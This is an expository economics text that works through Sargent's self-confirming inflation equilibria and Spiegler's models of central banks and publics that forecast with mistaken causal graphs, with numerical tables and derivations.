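The Keynesian government assumes that whatever else affects inflation is unrelated to unemployment. This is false because the surprise ε affects inflation, which in turn affects unemployment. All the inflation above the Nash rate comes from this assumption.

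The classical fit does well only because Sargent's model makes ε and η independent, as QuantEcon points out. Suppose some surprises come from oil prices, which raise inflation and unemployment together. The classical slope then becomes −κ + cov(ε, η)/σ²_ε, and inflation seems to reduce unemployment by less than it does. If the covariance is half of σ²_ε in the numerical example, the government estimates a trade-off of one half and sets inflation at 2.5 percent. This additional mistake leads to a better outcome than the Nash outcome.

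Sargent took the question of direction from King and Watson (1994), who studied monthly US data from 1954 to 1992. Keynesian model-builders in the 1960s wrote inflation as a function of unemployment plus a price shock, while monetarists wrote unemployment as a function of inflation plus a supply shock. King and Watson point out that either equation can be rearranged into the other by relabeling the coefficients and shocks, so data on the two variables cannot be used to choose between them.

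The choice still affects how economists estimate the equation. The Keynesians thought price shocks had little immediate effect on unemployment, so they treated unemployment as exogenous and regressed inflation on it. The monetarists looked for an instrument, a variable such as money growth that moves inflation but is unrelated to the supply shock.

King and Watson estimated the same two-equation system under three assumptions about the immediate effect of a point of inflation on unemployment. The Keynesian value, −1.56, came from inverting the Keynesian regression, and the monetarist value, −0.07, came from monetarist studies. The real business-cycle value was zero, because monetary disturbances do not affect unemployment in those models. Each assumption supplies just enough information to solve for the remaining coefficients, so the three versions fit the data equally well, but they imply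 different effects of disinflation. Under the Keynesian assumption, permanently lowering inflation by one point adds a total of 3.7 percentage-point-years of unemployment over five years. Under the monetarist assumption it adds about 1.5, and under the real business-cycle assumption essentially none.

The monetarist figure comes from studies that used instruments, so it is not a classical fit in Sargent's sense. Simply regressing unemployment on inflation would have given a much smaller number. King and Watson report a correlation of only −0.05 between the unpredictable monthly movements in the two variables, which makes r² equal to 0.0025, so the slopes from the two directions of fit would differ by a factor of about 400. The Keynesian estimate is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 1.61. The choice of direction therefore matters most when unemployment and inflation barely move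 together, which is also when the estimates are least reliable.

### What the two governments get wrong about policy

The classical government's estimated intercept can be written as c = U* + κa, so its equation is U = U* + κa − κπ, which is the true Phillips curve with expectations fixed at a. The government's only mistake is to treat the public's expectations as unaffected by its own policy, as described earlier.

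The Keynesian government makes that mistake and misjudges surprises as well. The difference shows up if each government considers cutting inflation to zero:

| Unemployment at zero inflation | Classical, starting from 5 | Keynesian, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's prediction | 10 | 25 |
| If the cut surprises the public | 10 | 15 |
| If the public expects the cut | 5 | 5 |

The Keynesian government does not choose the best inflation rate even when expectations are taken as given. With expected inflation fixed at 10, the best choice under the true Phillips curve is inflation of 7.5, which would bring unemployment to 7.5 and lower the loss from 125 to 112.5. At the Nash outcome, by contrast, no unexpected change in inflation would lower the loss.

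Sargent (2008) points out that such errors matter especially for a government, because its choice of policy depends on what it expects from policies whose results nobody will observe.

Spiegler (2014) translates the classical version into causal graphs. The true graph has two routes from policy to unemployment, a → π → U and a → e → U. The central banker's graph keeps the first and leaves e unconnected to anything. If the usual policy is a*, the banker therefore thinks the public will go on expecting a* whatever the bank does, and chooses a to minimise

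(U* − κ(a − a*))² + a².

In a personal equilibrium the chosen policy is the usual one, so a = a*, and the solution is again κU*.

Spiegler's translation changes the reason for the high inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's game, the government understands expectations but cannot commit. In Spiegler's example, the public sees the bank's action before forming its expectations, so a banker with the true graph would choose zero inflation, the Ramsey outcome, without any means of commitment. Spiegler's banker, with the wrong graph, behaves like someone who cannot commit.

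The translation captures the omission of expectations but not the inversion of the Phillips curve. The graph a → U → π does not represent Sargent's Keynesian government, because a banker who fitted it in Spiegler's way would estimate the effect of policy on unemployment directly, using the bank's occasional departures from its usual policy. Since the public sees each departure and adjusts its forecast, the estimated effect would be zero. Sargent's Keynesian government instead assumes that it can set inflation directly, and it predicts the effect on unemployment by inverting an equation that it estimated with inflation as the dependent variable.

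### What counts as confirmation

Both equilibria are self-confirming, but the Keynesian government's beliefs pass only the test it applies, which is a least-squares regression of inflation on unemployment. In the table of four combinations, its equation π = 12.5 − 0.5U gives the correct average inflation at every level of unemployment. The errors therefore average zero and are uncorrelated with unemployment, which is all that least squares requires.

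The inverted equation does not pass the corresponding test. When inflation is 11, U = 25 − 2π predicts unemployment of 3, but unemployment averages 4. When inflation is 9, it predicts 7, but unemployment averages 6. A government that used the equation to forecast unemployment would find its forecasts too low on average when inflation was high and too high when inflation was low. To make its forecast errors uncorrelated with inflation, it would have to change the slope from −2 to −1, the classical estimate. Whether the data confirm a belief therefore depends on which averages and covariances the government compares with its model.

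A committed Keynesian can reply that if unemployment is only one of the causes of inflation, there is no reason to expect the inverted equation to give the best forecast of unemployment from inflation. The Keynesian's own equation, together with the variance of unemployment, implies that regressing unemployment on inflation will give a slope of −1, as it does in the data. The graphs π → U and U → π are equivalent, so each can reproduce any joint distribution of the two variables. The failed forecasts are evidence against using the inverted equation to predict unemployment, but they don't establish which variable is the cause.

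An experiment would be more informative. If the Keynesian government cut inflation from 10 to 9 without warning, unemployment would rise to 6 on average, rather than the 7 the government expected. If it announced the cut and the public believed it, unemployment would stay at 5. The classical government would learn nothing from small unannounced cuts, because it already predicts their effects correctly, but an announced cut would reveal its mistake. Neither government has a reason to experiment, since each thinks its current policy is best. Sargent and Söderström call this an "experimentation trap".

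### Why neither government reaches the Ramsey outcome

Since average inflation is sU*, the government will choose zero inflation only if it estimates s to be zero. To arrive at that estimate, it would have to see inflation change without any change in unemployment, which happens when the public anticipates the change. But under a steady policy, all variation in inflation comes from surprises, which do move unemployment.

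A government can reach low inflation without a correct theory of expectations. In Phelps's 1967 model, the public forecasts inflation from a weighted average of past inflation. If inflation stays constant for long enough, people come to expect it, which Sargent calls the induction hypothesis. A government that knows how the public forecasts, and cares as much about the future as the present, eventually brings inflation down to zero because it sees that higher inflation will lower unemployment only for a while.

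In principle, a government could use a regression that includes past inflation to learn that a lasting rise in inflation has no lasting effect on unemployment. The coefficients on current and past inflation would add up to zero in the classical version, and the coefficients on past inflation would add up to one in the Keynesian version.

In the self-confirming equilibrium, adding past inflation to the regression does not help. When QuantEcon adds last period's unemployment and inflation to the classical government's regression, the Nash beliefs are still an equilibrium, with coefficients of zero on both added variables. The public expects the same inflation every period, so past inflation contains no information about expectations. The inflation coefficients add up to −κ, so the government sees a permanent trade-off. The public's forecasts are rational and unemployment averages U* at any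 steady rate of inflation, but the government's regression shows neither fact.

King and Watson describe the general version of this problem, which Lucas and Sargent raised in the early 1970s against the tests of the natural rate hypothesis then in use. Measure inflation as a deviation from its average, and suppose that a fraction ρ of each period's inflation carries over to the next. A rational forecast is then e = ρ times last period's inflation. Putting this into the true Phillips curve gives

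U = U* − κπ + κρ · (last period's π) + η.

An economist who adds up the inflation coefficients to find the long-run effect of inflation on unemployment gets −κ(1 − ρ), though the true long-run effect is zero. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a permanent one-point rise in inflation appears to lower unemployment by 0.1 points. In Sargent's equilibria ρ is zero, so the whole short-run effect appears to be permanent. To find the true effect, the economist would need data from an economy in which inflation had changed permanently, and a government that holds inflation steady around 5 or 10 percent does not produce such data.

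The government could produce something similar by accident if chance events changed its estimates and it changed policy in response. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) shows that a government that gives more weight to recent data does this repeatedly, moving close to zero inflation before returning to the Nash rate.

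## A public that treats output as an outside cause of inflation

In Sargent's models, the government has the wrong Phillips curve and the public forecasts correctly. In Spiegler's 2021 model of monetary policy, the source of the opening example, the central bank knows how the economy works and the public has the wrong causal graph.

### The benchmark with correct forecasts

In each period the bank learns its inflation target τ, which varies at random around zero, and chooses a. The public sees a and forms its forecast e. Inflation and output then follow from

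π = a + ε

y = π − λe + η,

where ε and η are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, with variances σ²_ε and σ²_η. The bank minimises the expected value of y² + (π − τ)².

Because the public sees the bank's action before forecasting, Kydland and Prescott's credibility problem does not arise. But the bank's two aims conflict. When λ is below 1, even fully expected inflation moves output, so the bank cannot pursue an unusual inflation target without pushing output away from zero.

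With rational expectations the public forecasts e = a. Output then averages (1 − λ)a for a given action, and the bank's expected loss is

(1 − λ)²a² + (a − τ)² + 2σ²_ε + σ²_η.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = τ / ((1 − λ)² + 1).

At λ = 1 the bank follows its target fully, because expected inflation has no effect on output. It moves by 0.8 of the target at λ = 1/2 and by half of the target at λ = 0. The two variances add to the loss but do not affect the choice of a.

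### The public's forecast

The public believes the causal graph a → π ← y. This graph reverses the arrow between inflation and output, makes output exogenous and leaves out expectations. It has no path from the bank's action to output, so monetary policy has no real effects in it. Spiegler compares it to monetary theory before Phelps and Friedman. Leaving out expectations is harmless in itself because the forecast depends only on a, so a regression that includes a already accounts for the forecast.

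To forecast inflation from the bank's action, the public needs to know what output to expect. The correct method is to average over the levels of output that occur when the bank takes that action:

E(π | a) = Σ P(y | a) · E(π | a, y), summing over y.

The public uses P(y) in place of P(y | a), because its graph implies that the two are the same.

The size of the resulting error depends on the regression behind E(π | a, y). Suppose the public's current rule is e = ga, where g is the number of points by which its forecast rises when the bank raises a by one point. Output is then

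y = (1 − λg)a + ε + η.

Someone who knows a and y can therefore work out the sum ε + η, but not the two parts. The best estimate of the inflation surprise ε is a fixed share of the sum,

b = σ²_ε / (σ²_ε + σ²_η).

If the two kinds of noise are equally variable, b is 1/2, and half of any unexplained output is on average due to the inflation surprise. Adding the estimated surprise to a gives

E(π | a, y) = a + b(y − (1 − λg)a) = (1 − b + bλg)a + by.

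The public can learn these two coefficients without knowing the true equations, because least squares will produce them from a long enough record of a, y and π.

A forecaster who put the correct expected output, (1 − λg)a, into the fitted equation would get back exactly a. The public puts in average output, which is zero, and gets

e = (1 − b + bλg)a.

The forecast is therefore too low by b times the amount by which output will on average exceed zero. In equilibrium the public's rule must agree with the rule it obtains from the data, so g = 1 − b + bλg, which gives

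e = a(1 − b) / (1 − bλ).

With λ = 1/2 and b = 1/2, the forecast moves by 2/3 of a, as in the opening example. A small version of that example shows what goes wrong. Let ε and η each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the bank aim 3 points above average, so that the public forecasts 2:

| Surprise ε | Noise η | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
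| −1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Output averages zero over all periods, but zero is unusually low for a period in which the bank aims high. In such a period, output is zero only when inflation comes in below the bank's aim. By assuming output of zero, the public in effect assumes that this has happened, so it forecasts inflation of 2.

### Refitting the equation

The formula 1 − b + bλg also describes what happens away from equilibrium. If the public uses some rule for a long time and then fits its equation to the resulting data, the formula gives the new coefficient on a. With λ and b both at 1/2, it gives the sequence in the opening example, which starts from correct forecasts:

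| Forecast per point of a | Average output per point of a | Refitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |
| 0.6875 | 0.656 | 0.672 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Ambuehl and colleagues describe the same loop in words. When forecasts respond less to the bank's action, expectations offset less of inflation's effect on output, so output moves more closely with the action. The public's assumption that output is unrelated to the action then becomes less accurate, and the next equation the public fits produces forecasts that respond even less.

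The process settles because each round multiplies the distance from 2/3 by bλ, which is 1/4 here. A public that began by ignoring the bank would approach 2/3 from below, through 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656.

The bank's policy rule doesn't appear in the formula because the regression controls for a. As long as a varies at all, the regression gives the same coefficients whether the bank follows its target closely or loosely. The loop runs through the public's own forecasts and their effect on output.

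### Why the errors average to zero

A least-squares equation passes through the averages of the data. The public always puts average output into its equation, so when it also puts in the average action, it gets average inflation. Since the equation is linear, its errors for actions above and below the average cancel out overall.

The same holds if the bank's average target is not zero. In *Managing Non-Rational Expectations*, which presents an earlier version of the model, Spiegler (2016) finds that the forecast is then a weighted average of the bank's current action and its usual one. With the numbers used here, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so if the bank usually aims for inflation of 2 percent and this time aims for 5, the public forecasts 4. If the bank switched to aiming for 5 on average, the public would forecast 5 on average once the public's data came from the new policy.

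The argument depends on linear equations and normally distributed variables. In a version where the bank has only two actions, the public can underestimate inflation on average.

### Why the forecast is right when only surprises matter

When λ = 1, the public's forecast is correct even though its graph is wrong. Output is then y = π − e + η, the public's forecast error plus noise. If the public forecasts e = a, output is ε + η, which does not depend on the bank's action. The public's belief that output is independent of policy is then true, so using average output does not distort its forecast.

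The public would also reach this rule by repeatedly refitting its model. With b = 1/2, a public that at first ignored the bank would get successive coefficient estimates of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1.

At the other extreme, λ = 0, forecasts have no effect on output. The coefficient is 1 − b, or 1/2 in the example, and refitting never changes it. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, calls someone in this position a "spectator", in contrast to an "actor", whose own choices influence the variable he mistakes for an outside cause. The actor's influence on output offsets the effect of inflation, so output is less closely related to policy and the mistake does less harm. Spiegler concludes that reverse causality can be less of a problem for people who act on it than for the scientists who study them.

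That conclusion compares economies with different values of λ. Within a single economy, the loop can make the forecasting error larger. When λ = 1/2, an analyst who fits the wrong graph to data from a public that forecasts correctly makes forecasts that respond to the bank 3/4 as much as they should. If the public instead learns from data shaped by its own mistaken forecasts, its forecasts respond only 2/3 as much as they should. Learning from its own data therefore removes part of the protection that the public gets from influencing output.

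### Why a more precise Phillips curve makes the error worse

One might expect the public to do better when the Phillips curve is less noisy. With λ below 1 it does worse:

| Variance of Phillips-curve noise η | b | Forecast per point of a |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the variance of ε | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Equal to the variance of ε | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| A quarter of the variance of ε | 0.8 | 0.33 |

When η is small, output is a very good guide to the inflation surprise, so the regression correctly gives it a large weight. But the public then fills in the wrong level of output, and this mistake matters more when the weight is larger. As the noise in the Phillips curve disappears, the forecast stops responding to the bank. When η is large, output is a poor guide to inflation, so the regression gives it little weight and the public's false belief about output has hardly any effect.

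Raising the variance of inflation surprises has the same effect as lowering the variance of the noise in the Phillips curve, because only their ratio matters. With rational expectations, neither variance would affect the forecast.

Noise had the opposite effect on Sargent's Keynesian government. The noisier unemployment was, the worse the government did, because it estimated its regression in one direction and used it in the other. Spiegler's public uses its regression in the direction it was estimated, and its only mistake is its assumption about output.

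### How the bank responds

The bank knows the public's forecasting rule and takes it into account. When the public forecasts e = ga, output averages (1 − λg)a, so the bank minimises

(1 − λg)²a² + (a − τ)²,

leaving out the noise. Its best choice is

a = τ / ((1 − λg)² + 1).

In equilibrium, 1 − λg equals (1 − λ)/(1 − bλ), which is larger than the 1 − λ of the benchmark whenever λ is between 0 and 1. With λ and b at 1/2, each point of policy moves output by 2/3 of a point instead of 1/2, and the bank moves by 9/13 of its target, about 0.69, instead of 0.8. Suppose that the target is 1.3 points above average:

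| | Correct forecasts | Wrong graph |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's action | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Public's forecast | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| Average output | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Average shortfall from inflation target | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Loss, without noise | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The bank does worse on both of its aims. If it kept its old rule and set *a* at 1.04, output would average 0.69 and the loss would be 0.55. Lowering *a* recovers only a little of what the bank loses because of the public's mistake.

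Spiegler relates the result to William Brainard's (1967) explanation of why central banks seem to respond weakly to shocks, which is that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly policy works should do less. In Spiegler's model with rational expectations, the bank's uncertainty about inflation gives it no reason for caution, since ε adds the same amount to the loss whatever the bank does. When the public uses the wrong graph, the bank does better by being cautious, because a larger variance of ε makes the public's forecasts more sluggish. If the variance of ε rises from one to four times that of η, the bank's response to its target falls from 0.69 to 0.59.

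Spiegler regards the sluggish forecasts as the main finding and the weaker policy as a product of the bank's particular loss function. Policy becomes stronger instead if the inflation target is fixed at zero and the output target varies, so that the bank wants high output in some periods and low output in others. With correct forecasts, the bank would set a at 0.4 of the output target. With the public's sluggish forecasts, it sets a at 6/13 of the target, or about 0.46. The public makes the same mistake as before, and its sluggish forecasts give each point of inflation a larger effect on output. Because this bank wants to move output, it responds more strongly to its target.

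## Which exogeneity assumptions distort the forecast

The public in Spiegler's model made two mistakes. It reversed the arrow between inflation and output, and it assumed that output is independent of the bank's action. To find out which mistake makes the forecasts sluggish, we can change only the public's graph and keep the economy the same, with inflation still equal to a + ε and output to π − λe + η.

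Suppose the public's graph has three arrows: a → y, a → π and y → π. The last one is backwards. Deleting a → y makes output an exogenous cause of inflation. Deleting a → π leaves output as the only channel from policy to inflation, and deleting y → π removes the reversal.

### Graphs in which output does not cause inflation

The last deletion is the easiest to deal with. Spiegler's Proposition 1 applies to every graph in which output is not a direct cause of inflation, as long as the public understands how the bank's target, its action and the forecast are related. Spiegler proves that in any equilibrium with linear forecasting and policy rules, the variances of ε and η have no effect, and the public makes the same forecast as a rational agent who either sees the bank's action or knows nothing about it.

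This holds because the public forecasts inflation from whatever it regards as inflation's direct causes. If these include the bank's action, a regression of inflation on them gives the correct forecast, a, because the surprise ε averages zero. Using the target τ gives the same forecast, since the bank's action is an exact function of τ. If the public thinks none of the model's variables cause inflation, it always forecasts average inflation, which is zero here. The noise η enters the economy only through output, which never enters the public's forecast.

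Spiegler also considers the case where the public sees only a noisy signal of the bank's action. If the public treats either the action or the signal as a cause of inflation, its forecast is as accurate as the signal allows.

The public can therefore forecast inflation correctly whatever else it believes about output, even if it leaves expectations out of the Phillips curve or thinks that output moves at random. Sargent's government needed to account for expectations because it had to predict unemployment, whereas Spiegler's public only has to predict inflation.

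### A reversed arrow with nothing missing

If y → π is restored, so that the public's model has all three arrows, the public averages over the levels of output that occur when the bank takes a given action. This method is correct whichever way causation runs. With λ = 1/2 and equally variable noise terms, the public's regression is π = 0.75a + 0.5y. When the bank aims 3 points above average, the public correctly expects output of 1.5 and forecasts inflation of 2.25 + 0.75 = 3. The forecast is rational even though the public reverses the direction of causation in the Phillips curve.

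Ambuehl and colleagues report that Spiegler's condition for judging an action correctly also guarantees correct predictions. The condition is that, in the person's graph or an equivalent one, the variables of interest are all directly linked to one another and have no causes outside the group. Because the public's graph links all three variables, reversing y → π produces an equivalent graph. In that graph, output causes neither the bank's action nor inflation, so the action and inflation satisfy the condition.

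The public can even be wrong about why output responds to policy and still expect the right level of output. In *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, Spiegler considers a forecaster who accepts the reversed arrow and thinks policy affects output only through the forecast, when it also does so through inflation. The error doesn't bias that expectation because the forecast moves exactly in step with the bank's action, so knowing one is as good as knowing the other.

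The same paper looks at false exogeneity without a reversed arrow. This needs a different economy, since output doesn't cause inflation in the monetary one. In Spiegler's example, a public-health authority wants the strength of a protective measure to match the severity of an outbreak. The measure reduces severity directly, but a stronger measure also makes people less careful. The authority knows that carelessness makes the outbreak worse but treats it as independent of the measure.

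Suppose that each unit of the measure directly lowers severity by 0.5 and raises carelessness by 0.5, and that each unit of carelessness raises severity by 0.5. If severity would be 1 without any measure, the right strength is 0.8. The authority ignores the measure's effect on carelessness, so it chooses 0.67. False exogeneity is enough to distort a decision. Noise plays no part here, because the authority regresses severity on its true causes and gets the right coefficients.

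A stronger response to the authority's own action also does not reduce the error, though it does for Spiegler's inflation forecasters. If carelessness rises one for one with the measure, the right strength is 1, but the authority still chooses 0.67.

### Output as the only channel of policy

Deleting a → π leaves the graph a → y → π. The public then predicts output correctly but thinks policy affects inflation only through output. Under this belief, anyone who knows output can ignore the bank's action when forecasting inflation. In reality, the bank affects inflation first, and output follows.

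To find the equilibrium, let the public's rule be e = ga and the bank's rule be a = hτ. Write m for 1 − λg, the average change in output when the bank raises a by one point. Then

y = ma + ε + η

π = a + ε.

The public regresses inflation on output alone and finds the slope

(m · var(a) + σ²_ε) / (m² · var(a) + σ²_ε + σ²_η).

For a given action it expects output of ma, so it multiplies this slope by ma to get its forecast. In equilibrium the result must equal ga:

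g = m(m · var(a) + σ²_ε) / (m² · var(a) + σ²_ε + σ²_η).

The bank minimises the same loss as before, which gives h = 1/(m² + 1). Then var(a) is h²σ²_τ, where σ²_τ is the variance of the inflation target. We have to solve the equations for g and h together because the bank's policy now affects the public's regression. Spiegler shows they have only one solution.

With λ = 1/2 and all three variances equal to 1, the solution is g = 0.451 and h = 0.625. These values imply m = 0.774 and var(a) = 0.391, so the regression slope is 0.583. The product of the slope and m is 0.451, which equals g.

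The forecast responds so little because output moves for several reasons, and inflation behaves differently in each case:

| Source of the movement in output | Inflation per point of output | Share of output's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's action | 1.29 | 10% |
| Inflation surprise ε | 1 | 45% |
| Phillips-curve noise η | 0 | 45% |

The regression slope of 0.58 is the average of the middle column, weighted by the shares on the right. To predict the effect of policy, the public would need the first figure, 1.29. It instead uses the average, which comes mostly from output movements unrelated to policy.

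If the bank's target varied more, the first row would have more weight and the forecasts would improve. Tripling the standard deviation of τ raises g from 0.45 to 0.66. A public that treats output as exogenous would not benefit, because its regression already controls for the bank's action.

This public also misforecasts inflation when only surprises affect output. At λ = 1 and with unit variances, its forecast rises by only 0.38 points for each point of a. As the variance of the inflation surprise grows, g approaches 1/2. Correct forecasts would not last, because output would stop responding to the bank's action and the public would conclude that the action does not affect inflation either.

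### The graphs compared

We can also delete both arrows that leave the bank's action, which makes output exogenous and the only cause of inflation. The public then sees no connection between policy and inflation, so its forecast is average inflation whatever the bank does. Noise has no effect on this forecast, even though the arrow between inflation and output is reversed. Reversing that arrow is therefore not sufficient for noise to matter in Spiegler's monetary model, though it is necessary.

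With λ = 1/2 and the variances of τ, ε and η all equal to 1, the equilibria are:

| Public's graph | Forecast per point of a | Average output per point of a | Bank's action per point of τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or reversed with all three arrows | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Output exogenous: a → π ← y | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Output as mediator: a → y → π | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| No response: y → π only | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

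When the forecast responds less, output moves more with the bank's action and the bank follows its target less closely. If the target is one point above average, the bank's loss without noise rises from 0.20 in the first row to 0.31, 0.37 and 0.50 in the other rows.

The order of the two middle rows depends on how noisy the Phillips curve is. Keeping the other two variances at 1, the forecast per point of a is:

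| Variance of Phillips-curve noise η | Output exogenous | Output as mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Noise helps a public that treats output as exogenous because it makes the regression give less weight to the wrong level of output. It hurts a public that treats output as the mediator, which uses the right level of output but forecasts inflation from output alone. When noise weakens the relation between output and inflation, policy seems to this public to have a smaller effect on inflation.

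Even as the noise in the Phillips curve disappears, the second public's forecast response rises only to about 0.71, because inflation surprises still account for most of the movement in output.

### Missing arrows as econometric assumptions

Econometricians make the same kinds of assumptions when they write down a system of equations. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) explains how to translate between these equations and causal diagrams. Each variable's equation contains its direct causes and a background factor that stands for everything the model leaves out. If the background factors of two variables are related, a dashed line with two arrowheads joins the variables in the diagram.

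*On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 1995) describes two ways to leave something out of a graph. A missing arrow is an exclusion restriction, which keeps a variable out of an equation, while a missing dashed line is an assumption that the background factors are independent. Econometricians usually state the second assumption in a weaker form, called orthogonality, which requires only that the explanatory variables be uncorrelated with the error term.

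The public that believes a → y → π has the equations

y = c₁a + u

π = c₂y + v,

where u and v are the background factors. It excludes a from the second equation and assumes that u and v are independent. Both assumptions are false. In the unit-variance example, v contains 0.55 points of inflation for each point of a, which is exactly the amount by which the public's forecast falls short. Least squares does make v uncorrelated with output, but only because its positive correlation with the bank's action offsets a negative correlation with u.

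Suppose this public kept the exclusion restriction and allowed u and v to be related. Least squares would no longer be suitable for estimating c₂, but the public could use the bank's action, a, as an instrument. By Pearl's general formula, the estimate is the covariance of a and π divided by the covariance of a and y, which here equals 1/m. Multiplying this by expected output, ma, gives the correct forecast, a.

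The public would still be wrong to think that output causes inflation and that policy works only through output. With normally distributed variables it could not discover this from data on a, y and π, because Pearl shows that a false instrument can fit any such data. Yet its forecasts would be right. The false exclusion restriction distorts the forecast only in combination with the false independence assumption. (At λ = 1 the method breaks down, since correct forecasts leave output unresponsive to policy and the covariance of a and y is zero.)

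Pearl notes that economists use "exogenous" in a weak sense, for a variable that the model does not try to explain, and in a stronger sense that also requires the variable to be independent of the unobserved causes. The public that treats output as exogenous could likewise leave output unexplained and still forecast correctly if it joined output and the bank's action with a dashed line. It would then look up how much output to expect for each action.

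Missing arrows also make a graph easier to refute. Pearl writes that when every variable is observable, no data can contradict a graph that links every pair of variables, but each missing link implies some independence that data can contradict. The reversed graph with all three arrows therefore can't be refuted. The graph a → π ← y implies that output and the bank's action are uncorrelated, but their correlation is 0.31 in the unit-variance equilibrium. The graph a → y → π implies that the bank's action doesn't help to predict inflation once output is known, but in its equilibrium, inflation is 0.61 points higher for each additional point of a with output held fixed.

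### Wrong control variables

People who estimate the effects of their own actions can make a similar mistake about those actions. If they compare the results of acting and not acting, they implicitly assume that the action is independent of the other causes of the result. Researchers control for other variables, such as age, to make this assumption more plausible, but they can easily choose the wrong ones.

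The harm from such mistakes depends on where the data come from. In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler describes parents who wonder whether playing chess improves school math. Chess has no effect, but the children who like it are exactly the ones who are good at math. Suppose that a fifth of children like chess, that doing well in math is worth 1, and that making an unwilling child play subtracts 0.5.

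If parents learn from the records of families that let children choose, they see that every chess player does well and no other child does. They conclude that chess is worth 1 and make all children play, at an average cost of 0.4 per child. But if later parents learn from those children's records, chess appears less beneficial, because many of the players are now bad at math.

In equilibrium, out of every 100 children, the 20 who like chess play, and so do 20 of the 80 who don't. Half of the players do well and none of the other children do, so chess appears to have a benefit of 0.5, which exactly equals the loss from imposing it. The average loss is 0.1 per child, a quarter of the loss with outside data.

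The protection is complete in some cases where everyone has the same preferences. Suppose a costly health measure is useless, and some people have data on age while others do not. Those with the data control for age, find no effect and never use the measure. Those without it cannot vary their choice with age. Since nobody's use of the measure depends on age, age cannot create a false correlation between the measure and health, so even people who do not control for age find no effect. A researcher who did not control for age could still find a false effect in records from another population, where older people used the measure more.

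People who use good controls can also help those who don't. In another of Spiegler's examples, extreme sports are dangerous but attract young people, who have fewer injuries anyway. People who ignore age therefore underestimate the danger. Those who control for age avoid the sports whether they are young or old, which weakens the link between age and participation in the data. In the equilibrium where some people make the mistake, the largest possible loss is two thirds smaller when half the population ignores age than when everyone does.

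This protection can disappear when different people control for different things. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 1 if its financial and technical conditions are both good, and nothing otherwise. Each condition is good half the time, independently of the other. Half the firms rely on a financial analyst and half on a technical analyst, and each analyst controls only for the condition he studies. The firms can take an action that costs 0.5 and has no effect on profit.

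In one equilibrium, each firm takes the action whenever its own analyst sees good conditions. The financial analyst looks at past firms with good finances. Two thirds of those that took the action were profitable and none of the others were, so he concludes that the action is worth 2/3, more than it costs. But the firms with good finances that did not act were all following technical analysts who had seen poor technical conditions. The technical analyst makes the same mistake in reverse, and the average firm loses 0.25.

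Spiegler shows that when each group controls for a variable that the other does not, losses can be as large in equilibrium as with outside data. More information can even make everyone worse off. If the firms with technical analysts had no data on either condition, the financial analysts would correctly find that the action has no effect, and no firm would take it.

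## When the public's forecasts are wrong on average

The central bank in Spiegler's model cannot use the errors in the public's sluggish forecasts to raise output permanently, because those errors cancel out. When only inflation surprises affect output, the public would have to underestimate inflation on average for as long as the policy lasts.

Economists once took this possibility seriously. Sargent's Econlib entry on rational expectations quotes Robert Hall, who wrote in 1973 that the benefits of inflation come from tricking people into doing what is good for society but not for themselves. Robert Lucas then showed that a government cannot reliably manipulate the errors of rational forecasters, because those errors are unpredictable. Nelson (1978) stated the consequence for Minneapolis Fed readers in *Rational Expectations*: "Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy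 to lower unemployment rates".

Lucas's argument assumes rational expectations, so it does not cover people who fit a wrong causal graph. Whether a central bank can fool these people on average depends on which graph they fit.

### Which graphs give forecasts that are right on average

Suppose someone sees one variable and forecasts the others with a causal graph fitted to unlimited data. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* (2020), Spiegler proves that the average forecast of every variable equals its true average, for every possible data distribution, if and only if the graph links every pair of variables that it treats as direct causes of a common effect. Statisticians call such a graph perfect.

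The graph a → π ← y fails the condition because it has no link between the bank's action and output. The graph a → y → π meets the condition, although it is also false. The dieter's chain meets it too, which is why her errors averaged out.

The proof that the condition is sufficient takes only a few lines. If a graph has no unlinked common effects, then for any variable in it there is an equivalent graph in which that variable has no causes. Someone who fits the equivalent graph takes the variable's distribution straight from the data and so gets it right. This applies both to the variable the person sees, s, and to the one the person forecasts, x. Writing p for the true distribution and p_G for the fitted belief, and summing over s,

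Σ p(s) · p_G(x | s) = Σ p_G(s) · p_G(x | s) = p_G(x) = p(x).

The left side averages the person's beliefs about x over the values of s that actually occur. The first step holds because the person has the distribution of s right, and the last step holds because the person has the distribution of x right. p_G(x | s) need not be correct for any particular s.

A lamp that lights only when two switches are both on shows why the condition is also necessary. Each switch is on half the time, and somebody nearly always flips them together, so the lamp is lit about half the time. An observer knows how the lamp works but thinks the switches are independent.

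| Observer sees | Observer's forecast | Average forecast | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first switch | Lamp lit with probability 1/2 if the switch is on, 0 if it is off | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The lamp | First switch on with probability 1 if the lamp is lit, 1/3 if it is dark | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Something unrelated | Lamp lit with probability 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the first row, an observer who sees the first switch on should be almost certain that the lamp is lit, but thinks the second switch is as likely to be off as on. When the first switch is off, the observer correctly forecasts a dark lamp, so no opposite error offsets the first. Any graph with an unlinked common effect contains three variables arranged like the lamp and its two switches, and Spiegler completes the proof by constructing data in which the graph's other variables don't interfere.

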